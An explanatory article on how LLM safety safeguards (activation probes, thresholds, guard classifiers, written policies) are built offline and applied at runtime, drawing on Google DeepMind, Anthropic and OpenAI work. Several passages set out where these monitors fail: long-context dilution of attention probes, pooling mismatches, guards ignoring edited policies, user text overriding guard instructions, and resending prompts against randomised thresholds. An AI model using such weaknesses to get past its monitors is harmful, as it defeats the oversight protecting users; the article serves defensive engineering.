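# Separating offline artifact generation from runtime inference in language model safety systems

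## What is prepared in advance, and what runs on each request?

Companies that offer a large language model to the public usually add safeguards that check what users ask and what the model answers, and that can block an exchange, log it or pass it on for closer review. Developers do most of the work on these safeguards in the offline phase, before the system starts serving requests. They collect example prompts, train classifiers, choose the score threshold that triggers an alarm, test the result and save the products as files. At runtime, the phase in which the deployed system answers requests, the serving system applies these files to each request. An artifact is any stored product of the offline phase that the serving system loads, such as a classifier's weights, an alarm threshold, a written prompt or a configuration file.

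The large developers work this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on preparing to release its Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection. Here "offline" means outside the live request path, not prepared in advance. With the earlier GPT‑5.6, OpenAI had already added classifiers that run on the model's internal activations. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed similar classifiers in the public versions of Gemini. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems closely, and much of the direct evidence on how artifacts age comes from 2026 preprints on small open models.

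### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chat application, the serving system first has to turn the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model takes as input. It wraps the messages in a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and a tokeniser cuts the result into tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running open models, compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models with the same ancestor. They mark the speaker differently, and either would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Some tokenisers also add start and end tokens that the template already contains, and the duplicates hurt performance too. The template is itself an artifact and, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your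 Chat Templates*, is distributed with the tokeniser.

The tokens then pass through the model. A checkpoint is one fixed set of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights form a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. The model computes activations anyway to produce an answer, so a classifier that uses them adds little computation if the operator can access them. Operators run models on an inference engine, software that manages memory and hardware to serve many requests efficiently, and somebody has to add code that copies the activations out. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a popular open-source engine, because the standard package gave no access to important internal states.

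Two kinds of classifier can now score the request. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A guard classifier is a separate model that takes the text of the prompt, the answer or both. If either classifier's score reaches a set threshold, the serving system may refuse or run a second classifier that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe scores every exchange, about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a guard classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. Scoring continues while the model writes, so the system can cut an answer off partway.

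### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study such probes on public models of 9 billion parameters or fewer and write the score of a prompt x as

s(x) = w·z(x) + b, with a flag if s(x) ≥ T.

Here z(x) is the standardised activation. Start from h(x), one activation vector for the whole prompt at one chosen layer. From each coordinate, subtract the mean of that coordinate over the probe's training prompts, and divide by its standard deviation over the same prompts:

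z_i(x) = (h_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i.

The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, b is a constant, and T is the threshold. Logistic regression finds the w and b that give harmful training prompts high scores and benign ones low scores. Shire and Kim used 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, held out a fifth of them, tried the probe at every second layer of the model, and kept the layer where it best separated the held-out prompts.

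At runtime, the serving system computes h(x) and the sum. It loads everything else from stored artifacts: w, b, the means and standard deviations, the layer number, T, and the pooling rule, which turns one vector per token into one vector or score per prompt.

This example uses invented numbers and two coordinates instead of thousands. The stored means are (2, −1), the standard deviations are (0.5, 2), the weights are w = (1.2, −0.8), and b = −0.5. The threshold is T = 2.5. A three-token prompt produces the activations (3.2, −3), (3.6, −5) and (2.2, −1) at the stored layer.

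1. The pooling rule is the mean over tokens, so h(x) = (3, −3).
2. Standardising gives z(x) = ((3 − 2)/0.5, (−3 + 1)/2) = (2, −1).
3. The score is 1.2 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) − 0.5 = 2.7.
4. Since 2.7 ≥ 2.5, the system flags the prompt.

If the serving code skipped the second step and used the raw h(x), it would run without crashing, but it would be applying a different probe and the score would be 5.5.

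### Where the threshold comes from

Developers set T on a calibration set, a stored collection of inputs. Shire and Kim use only benign prompts and set T to the smallest prompt score that at most 1% of the prompts reach or exceed. With 1,000 prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can shift it. Shire and Kim therefore repeat the split into calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and average the results.

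The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the safeguard flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The pair of rates at the deployed threshold T is the operating point, and raising T lowers both. A false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 flags in every million benign requests. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. Instead of setting a target rate, Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data, in which they chose to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

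Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts at the threshold the safeguard uses. In Shire and Kim's results for Mistral-7B before any update, the probe had an AUROC of 0.917 on one public dataset, Aegis 2.0, but caught 39.6% of harmful prompts at the 1% threshold. On another, WildGuardMix, the figures were 0.970 and 71.3%.

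The threshold also depends on the scale of the score. Shire and Kim compare the raw score with T, while Kramár and colleagues first use the logistic function to convert it to a number between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.9 on the converted scale corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2.

### Layer, template and pooling

Go back to the invented prompt, keep every stored number and change only the pooling rule.

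| Pooling rule | Score | At T = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over tokens | 2.70 | flag |
| Last token only | −0.02 | pass |
| Highest score of any token | 4.94 | flag |
| Highest value in each coordinate, then one score | 3.34 | flag |

Averaging the activations before applying a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the probe's scores afterwards. The order does matter when taking a maximum, yet both versions are called max pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each activation coordinate across tokens, while *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores every token with the probe and takes the highest score. The word "max" in a configuration file therefore doesn't specify which rule to use.

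On real models, a mismatch between how a direction is fitted and how prompts are scored can reduce performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions to the last token's activation, then scored each prompt by its highest-scoring token (max pooling). This did worse than last-token scoring in all six cases, with the largest loss, 0.10 AUROC, on truthfulness. The experiment included no direction fitted to all tokens, so it is evidence against mixing the two rules but doesn't show whether max pooling is worse when a developer uses it for both fitting and scoring.

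"Last token" is also ambiguous when the prompt is in a chat template. In the Qwen3 template, the final token before the answer is always a line break. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first read the activation at that line break and got a probe accuracy of about 93%. Reading it at the last token of the actual text gave 99.2%. The probe separated short-term from long-term orientation, not harmful from benign prompts, but anyone building a harm probe on the same template has to choose between the same positions.

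Some probes learn their pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison an attention probe, in which a trained query vector assigns each token a weight. This vector must be stored along with w and b. A developer may also choose to use different pooling rules in training and at runtime. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens in training but use an exponential moving average at runtime, because it requires storing only one number per conversation. Their default probe reads all layers at once, since probes on fewer layers let more attacks through, so "the layer number" can be a list.

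In serving code, each of these choices can take a single line. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives a vLLM example that fixes the target layer at 16, about halfway through a 32-layer model, and writes the last-token rule as an array index. The same code would still run on a 48-layer model, but it would read the activations a third of the way through.

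### The guard classifier

In the usual design, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) outlines, a guard classifier reads a prompt, and optionally a response, and returns a verdict over a list of hazard categories. Guard classifiers do not use the activations of the models they protect. The same paper reports that current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters, though OpenAI has released larger ones, at a nominal 20 and 120 billion. At that size, they need far more computation than probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a pass through Gemma 3 4B, a model in the guards' size range, takes about 8 billion.

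Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) was the early template for this design. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on prompts and responses labelled by an in-house team. Each input to the guard has four parts: numbered guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the output format. The first token of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability is the score. To make the verdict follow the guidelines in the input, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training example and relabelled it as safe.

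Developers put a guard's policy either in its weights or in its input. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for user prompts, learned its policy in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier only infers the policy from labelled examples, so a new policy requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as input along with each item they classify. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* places the policy in the system message and the content in the user message, calls for explicit output instructions, and lists three levels of reasoning effort. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, states that the guard works correctly only with the company's harmony message format. An operator can edit the written policy in a minute without retraining, but the edited text is a new artifact. OpenAI also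 notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

### What depends on what

The checkpoint an operator serves often differs from the one the developer released. Operators may quantise the model, which means storing or computing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and about 3.5 at 4 bits. They may also use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Operators can load the addition separately or merge it into W. Before training, the addition has no effect, and Shire and Kim confirmed that the base model's activations were bit-for-bit identical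 with their untrained LoRA additions. A trained addition changes the activations, as quantisation does, but the probe's w, b and T stay the same.

| Artifact | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Chat template and tokeniser | The format in which the checkpoint saw conversations during training |
| Probe weights w and b | Checkpoint (with its precision and any LoRA add-on), layer, chat template, pooling rule, labelled training prompts |
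| Means and standard deviations | The same checkpoint, layer, template and pooling rule, and the same training prompts |
| Layer number and pooling rule | The checkpoint's architecture, the template's token positions, the inference engine's way of storing activations |
| Guard classifier's weights | The guard's own base model, its labelled examples, the policy behind the labels, the input format |
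| Guard's policy prompt | The current written policy, the guard's checkpoint, the message format and output instructions |
| Steering vector (a direction that the system adds to, removes from or limits in the activations to change behaviour) | Checkpoint, layer, template, example prompts, strength setting |
| Threshold T | The classifier that produces the score, the scale of the score, the calibration set, the chosen error rate |

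The threshold T depends on everything its classifier depends on, but the file that stores it may contain only a single number. A T of 2.5 loads without an error alongside any checkpoint, and the classifier's weights w load alongside any checkpoint whose activations have the right length. An operator can't tell which model, template and calibration set the files came from unless the developer records this separately.

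## Why are safeguards built offline instead of on the fly?

A file can go stale only because developers make it before operators use it. If a system trained a new probe for every request, the probe would always match the current model, but the user would wait a long time. Shire and Kim's probe needed 4,000 labelled prompts, and the model has to process each of them before training can start. More realistically, a safeguard could keep learning from live traffic, or it could keep fixed weights and read a written policy with each request, as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

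### Origins in machine-learning engineering

The division between offline and runtime work is older than language-model safeguards. Drawing on experience at Google, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explained why machine-learning systems are cheap to launch but expensive to maintain. One reason is that some models take their input from other systems, such as a table that sorts words into topics. If the table's owners correct an error in it, a model that had adapted to the error can get worse. The paper suggests freezing a copy of the table and using it until someone has fully vetted the new version. However, the frozen copy may go stale, and engineers have to maintain several versions.

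*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, describes a separate export step between training and serving. Developers check the model on held-out data just before they export it. A fault found then calls for an email, while a fault in a live model may mean paging an engineer. Both documents report experience with products such as advertising, ranking and spam filtering, not controlled experiments. Spam filtering is the closest to a safeguard, because spammers adapt to the filter.

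### Labels, training and delay

Developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of examples by hand under an existing policy, a process OpenAI describes as slow and costly. That work can't be done between a user's question and the model's answer, which is a strong reason to label examples offline. The policy itself may not need to be fixed offline, though, because a guard model that reads its policy can be given a new rule without new labels.

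Guards often sit on the critical path, meaning that a request can't proceed until the guard has finished, so delay matters. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, notes that an accurate guard can still be too slow to deploy. Developers train a guard once per version, but the operator runs it on every request, so it makes sense to move work out of the request. For content that has appeared before, an operator can compute the verdict in advance. Child-safety teams do this with hash matching, which compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of verified abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that these teams need a classifier only for new images.

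The limit on delay isn't absolute, though. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. OpenAI also runs some checks asynchronously, so the user gets a fast response and the company can still intervene if a check finds unsafe content.

### A fixed version to test and restore

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may need weeks to test a classifier. If its weights change during that time, their early findings apply to an older version. Sculley and colleagues observe that live systems that update over time often influence their own behaviour, which makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release.

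Measurements of a safeguard continue to apply if its version is fixed. For example, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in November 2026. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, its model card shows that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. Those figures apply to one version, so if the classifier kept learning after release, nobody could say whether the gap had changed without measuring it again.

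A fixed version also gives developers something to compare a replacement with. Zinkevich recommends running the old and new models on the same sample of queries and measuring how much their results differ. He also recommends comparing a model with itself, which should produce almost no difference.

If a new version starts blocking ordinary users, an operator who kept the old files can load them again. After an incident, an auditor can rerun the request with the stored version. Sculley and colleagues argue that configuration files should also go through full code review and be kept in a repository, and that it should be easy to see how two models' settings differ. But restoring one file is not enough if other components have changed since. They call this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and give the example of a manually set threshold that may become invalid when the model updates.

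Old versions are also safer in an archive than in live code. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly.

### Learning from live traffic

A safeguard that learned from live traffic would take its training examples partly from the people it is meant to stop. If it treated every request that passed without a complaint as benign, an attacker could reword a harmful request until some versions passed, then send many more like them. Each one would train the safeguard to classify such requests as harmless. Freezing the weights prevents this between releases. If developers later train on logged traffic, the bad examples can still get in, but the developers have a chance to inspect them first.

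Sculley and colleagues describe the underlying mechanism, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data out of the model's influence. Their examples are accidental feedback loops rather than sabotage, so they support the reasoning but do not show how often users would succeed in corrupting a safeguard.

Even without an attacker, a filter skews the training data for its next version if developers train only on messages that users saw. Zinkevich gives the example of a filter that blocks 75% of unwanted messages. He suggests delivering a random 1% of all traffic unfiltered and training on that. The filter would still block at least 74% of unwanted messages. For email, this means users see a little more spam, but deliberately answering 1% of requests for weapons instructions would be hard to defend. Developers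 of a prompt classifier can instead have reviewers label blocked prompts without the model answering them.

### Dangerous training data

Some training data is too dangerous or illegal to keep near a public service. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example, is a crime in most of the world. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If a safeguard trained itself at runtime, the serving system would need access to those images, whereas a classifier trained offline can be deployed with only its weights.

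The organisations that use the classifier don't even need those. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that selected organisations get access through an API, an interface for sending images to the classifier and receiving scores. In early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones.

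However, few people can repair such a classifier. An organisation worried about the lower detection rate for Black children can't easily collect more examples and retrain. Even OpenAI depends on third parties for the data. Most safeguards involve less restricted material, so the argument is weaker for them.

### Training-serving skew

The split can also lead to training-serving skew, a difference between a model's performance in training and in serving. Zinkevich lists three causes. The two pipelines may handle data differently, as in the earlier example of serving code that skipped standardisation. The data may change between training and serving. The model may also affect its own future inputs, for instance when users reword whatever it blocks.

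Zinkevich separates these effects by comparing a model's performance on training data, held-out data, next-day data, and live data. Performance usually drops somewhat from training to held-out data and again from held-out to next-day data, but neither drop necessarily means that anything is broken. When next-day data is compared with live data, the same example should get exactly the same result in both pipelines, so a discrepancy probably means an engineering error.

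To prevent such errors, Zinkevich advises teams to share code between the pipelines and to log the inputs the model receives at serving time. For a probe, those inputs are activations. With 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, the activations from one layer take up about 8 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. If logging them all takes too much space, Zinkevich's fallback of logging a small fraction of examples would be enough to check that the two pipelines agree.

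Skew often causes no visible failure. Google's Play store once used a table that had been out of date for six months, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. A similar fault in a safeguard could last longer, because an app store can count installs but nobody automatically counts the harmful requests that a safeguard misses.

### Slow reactions

A frozen safeguard can't respond to a new kind of misuse until developers release another version. How much this matters depends on how fast the inputs change. Zinkevich suggests measuring how much performance a model loses when it is a day, a week or a quarter old. At Google, an outdated model for Play search could do harm in under a month. He wants learned spam models updated at least daily.

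Developers can update a safeguard daily and still build it offline by producing a new file each day and checking it before export. However, this leaves less time for testing, since a classifier that is replaced after one day can't get three weeks of red-teaming. Retraining loops against new attacks involve the same trade-off.

### Reading the policy at request time

Guards that take a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, shorten this cycle. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches a model with a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

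With Safety Reasoner, only the policy moves to runtime. OpenAI still trained the model's weights offline, by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Retraining has continued, and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 attributes improvements in its safety reasoning model partly to new training.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the guards on internal and public tests. In the internal test, each input came with several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. The public tests used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that violate the policy) and the true-positive rate, so a low value of either lowers the score.

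| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the guards' accuracy on each individual policy. For illustration, if each input came with five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, though OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies. The guards clearly improve on the general models they came from, but the smaller guard leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points in the first column. The table doesn't include a traditional classifier, so it doesn't measure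 the advantage that OpenAI concedes to well-trained ones. *CourtGuard* (2026), an outside test, measured 91.9% accuracy for the 20-billion-parameter guard in one setting, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the task.

Guards that take a policy as input may not actually apply it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested small open models with lists of rules. Removing only the rule that an unsafe example violated made "safe" the correct verdict, but DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, switched to "safe" in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. Reordering the rules without changing the policy's meaning lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%.

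New prohibitions are a particular weakness. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on content that is normally acceptable but forbidden by the supplied policy. The best SingGuard model judged 57% of these cases correctly, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general baseline. An operator adding a prohibition would want to edit the policy instead of retraining the guard, but a guard that falls back on its training would miss the change. Neither study ran these tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, so its weakness could be larger or smaller.

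Reasoning seems to help, but it is slow. Li and colleagues found explicit reasoning more than ten times slower than a direct verdict. Their guard compresses the reasoning into ten internal vectors and runs about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, with an average accuracy of 84.5%. But NVIDIA's *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning guards need significantly fewer training examples to be competitive, so some of the extra computation at runtime is offset by less work offline. OpenAI limits the runtime computation with a cascade, in which small, fast classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews.

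Reading the policy at runtime also creates a security risk, because the guard receives the policy and the attacker's text in the same input. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make its guard models output a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The smaller guard resisted in 51.2% of cases and the larger in 72.8%, both lower than the models they were based on. The test used the guards for chat, which OpenAI advises against, so it doesn't measure how often they fail at classification. Still, a guard that reads a policy has instructions an attacker can try to override, unlike a linear probe.

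The policy text therefore needs the same treatment as any other artifact. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of guards against data leaks from coding agents, tested four models with the same frozen policy file on a frozen set of 927 prompts. It also compared the natural-language policy with the same content in a structured format. Developers can also get ready-made policies, such as the set written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard that OpenAI announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Even the order of the rules can change verdicts, so an operator who edits such a policy has to rerun the tests before relying on it.

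## How do classifiers and probes get from a dataset to live traffic?

Two companies have described their pipelines in enough detail to follow them from the first labelled prompt to a live request. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their paper describes research versions of the probes, which may differ from those in the public Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a system to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested it on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

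### Google DeepMind's data

Cyberattacks are hard to classify because an attacker looking for a flaw in a program and an engineer fixing it may ask almost the same question. Kramár and colleagues therefore collected two kinds of benign prompts. One is ordinary traffic, mostly chat and coding requests with personal details removed. The other is "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Security experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives.

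The training set has only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and 41 synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several messages. The paper also lists hard negatives among the training data but gives no separate count. The researchers used a validation set to choose between trained probes and set the threshold, and a test set to report results. No prompt appears in more than one set.

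The benign training traffic came from one Google product, and the benign validation and test traffic came from another. None of the benign validation prompts involved coding, while all of the benign test prompts did. A threshold that merely suited the validation traffic would therefore have no special advantage on the test traffic.

Some test material had no counterpart in training. It included known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get past safeguards, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To make the long prompts, the researchers filled them with public code repositories and placed the actual request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. They left 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks out of the test because those contained requests from the training data.

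### Training, seeds and the threshold

The researchers ran each prompt through Gemini and saved the activations from one layer halfway through the model. They could then train probes on a machine too small to hold Gemini and test them on ordinary processors. They trained each probe for 1,000 steps, using the whole training set at every step.

Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend recomputing the activations during training, because moving saved ones in and out of storage took much longer than producing them again. Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of layers the probes use. Anthropic's probe uses every layer, so saving its activations would take many times more space.

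Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Choosing that probe over one from a middling seed lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though in one design the chosen probe did slightly worse. Changing the design had a larger effect. With middling seeds, the error was about 2.5% for the best design and 6.4% for a simple linear average.

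The weighted error also determines the threshold. Write F for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, H for the false-positive rate on hard negatives, and M for the miss rate, the share of attacks that the probe doesn't flag. With one dataset of each kind, the error at threshold T is

E(T) = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57,

and the researchers choose the T that makes it smallest. A further dataset adds its own weighted term to the top and its weight to the bottom. However, the paper's table of splits puts only two datasets in the validation set, short ordinary traffic and short attacks. That leaves (50·F + 5·M)/55, and hard negatives have no influence on the threshold.

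Suppose one threshold flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 × 0.3% + 5 × 10%)/55, or about 1.18%. A second threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 5% of attacks, so its error is (50 × 1% + 5 × 5%)/55, or about 1.36%. The rule selects the first threshold, even though that threshold misses twice as many attacks. This fits the researchers' view that attacks are very rare and false alarms on ordinary users should almost never happen.

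### Why did validation miss the long-context failure?

One of the designs was an attention probe, whose score is a weighted average of one value per token. The Gemini version adds up several such averages, called heads. The probe missed 9.98% of short attacks, close to the 8.58% missed by the design that the researchers eventually selected, but it missed 87.88% of long attacks.

The likely reason is that the other tokens dilute the harmful ones in the average. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each with weight 1,000 and value 5, and the rest of the prompt is code, with weight 1 and value −1 per token. With 1,000 tokens of code, the weighted average is about 4.9 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000, the average falls to −0.4, because the code's combined weight is nine times that of the harmful request.

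Training on long prompts fixed most of this. The same kind of probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations from so many million-token prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to write a custom system to load them in pieces.

They also found a remedy that takes less compute, which is to change how the probe pools its scores. The selected design computes an attention-weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the invented example, a stretch inside the harmful request scores 5 no matter how much code surrounds it. This probe was trained only on short prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks.

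| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| Selected design (highest ten-token average) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, highest value per head at runtime | 0.0% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 21.93% |
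| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |

The difference between 1.34% and 3.03% is only a few prompts. The other rates in that column correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231, so 3.03% is seven prompts. No whole number of misses out of 231 gives 1.34%, so the researchers may have tested that probe on a slightly different set. They also selected the design after comparing test results, which may make its results look slightly better than they should.

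Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because any one of a million tokens might score high by accident. The probe in the fourth row, which was trained with attention weights but scored by its highest values, flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes many of these isolated spikes.

The validation data contained no long prompts, so it could not have revealed the failure. An appendix lists some long prompts under validation, but the researchers state that their main experiments used long prompts only for evaluation. Two probes that did equally well on short traffic and short attacks would get the same validation error, even if one caught every long attack and the other caught none. Trying 100 seeds didn't help, because the researchers ranked them by the same error. On public datasets where training and test prompts came from the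 same source, the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs.

Average error can hide failures on long prompts even when the test set includes them. The attention probe's weighted test error of 3.53% was slightly better than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model used as a classifier. An earlier version of the error formula gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, and under that version the attention probe ranked third of 15 classifiers while missing 92% of long attacks.

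Adding long prompts to the validation set takes much less compute than training on them. The researchers did this in a separate experiment with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, and long prompts counted towards each design's validation score. The researchers retrained the final design on their usual short data, and it missed 4.76% of long attacks. This suggests that developers can train on short prompts if the validation set resembles the traffic they expect, though one search is weak evidence.

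The two linear rows probably understate what linear probes can do. On public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

### Scoring one token at a time

As a model generates text, each new token changes the weighted average that an attention probe computes over the tokens so far. Kramár and colleagues show that the serving system can update this average without reprocessing earlier tokens.

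Let A be the average so far and Z the sum of the weights so far. A new token arrives with weight e^s and value v, where s is the probe's attention score for that token. The serving system then makes two updates:

1. Z_new = Z + e^s
2. A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new) · (v − A)

If the first token has weight 1 and value −1, then Z = 1 and A = −1. A second token with weight 3 and value 3 makes Z = 4 and moves the average by 3/4 of the distance from −1 to 3, so A = 2. Computing the average from scratch gives (−1 + 9)/4, which is also 2.

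The system therefore stores two numbers per head, whatever the length of the conversation, and can discard the activations. In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, since Z could grow too large for the computer to represent. For the selected design, it also stores the last ten tokens' results and the highest average so far. This method requires a probe with one fixed query vector per head and doesn't work for a probe with several layers of attention.

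### Two thresholds and a second classifier

The probe tends to make mistakes on prompts that score near the threshold, so Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts for Gemini, but none reduced both false positives and false negatives.

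The threshold search sorts the prompts by probe score and starts with all of them going to Flash. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the list, labeling the lowest scores benign and the highest harmful. At each step, it takes from the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. The added error is sometimes negative, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that Flash gets wrong. The best cascade therefore had a lower error than Flash alone, and sending more prompts to Flash increased the error.

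The share of prompts Flash has to handle is less clear. The main text gives 8% for the best setting, while an appendix gives about 3%. The researchers also report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean Flash handles about 2% of prompts if the probe costs almost nothing to run. These figures may describe different settings. The researchers drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, and the error bars for most settings overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

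An operator could also choose at random between two pairs of thresholds to hit an exact budget. The researchers advise against this when screening for misuse, because an attacker could resend the same prompt until the system let it through. They show that the setting with the lowest error never needs randomness.

### Anthropic's written constitution

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a pipeline that starts with a written "constitution" instead of collected prompts. The constitution lists what the model may and may not help with. It allows college chemistry homework, for example, but not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the treaty on chemical weapons. Developers generate synthetic training examples from these rules and fine-tune language models on them as guard classifiers. The constitution is used only offline, and the serving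 system loads only the classifiers.

The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more compute and refused 0.38% more harmless requests.

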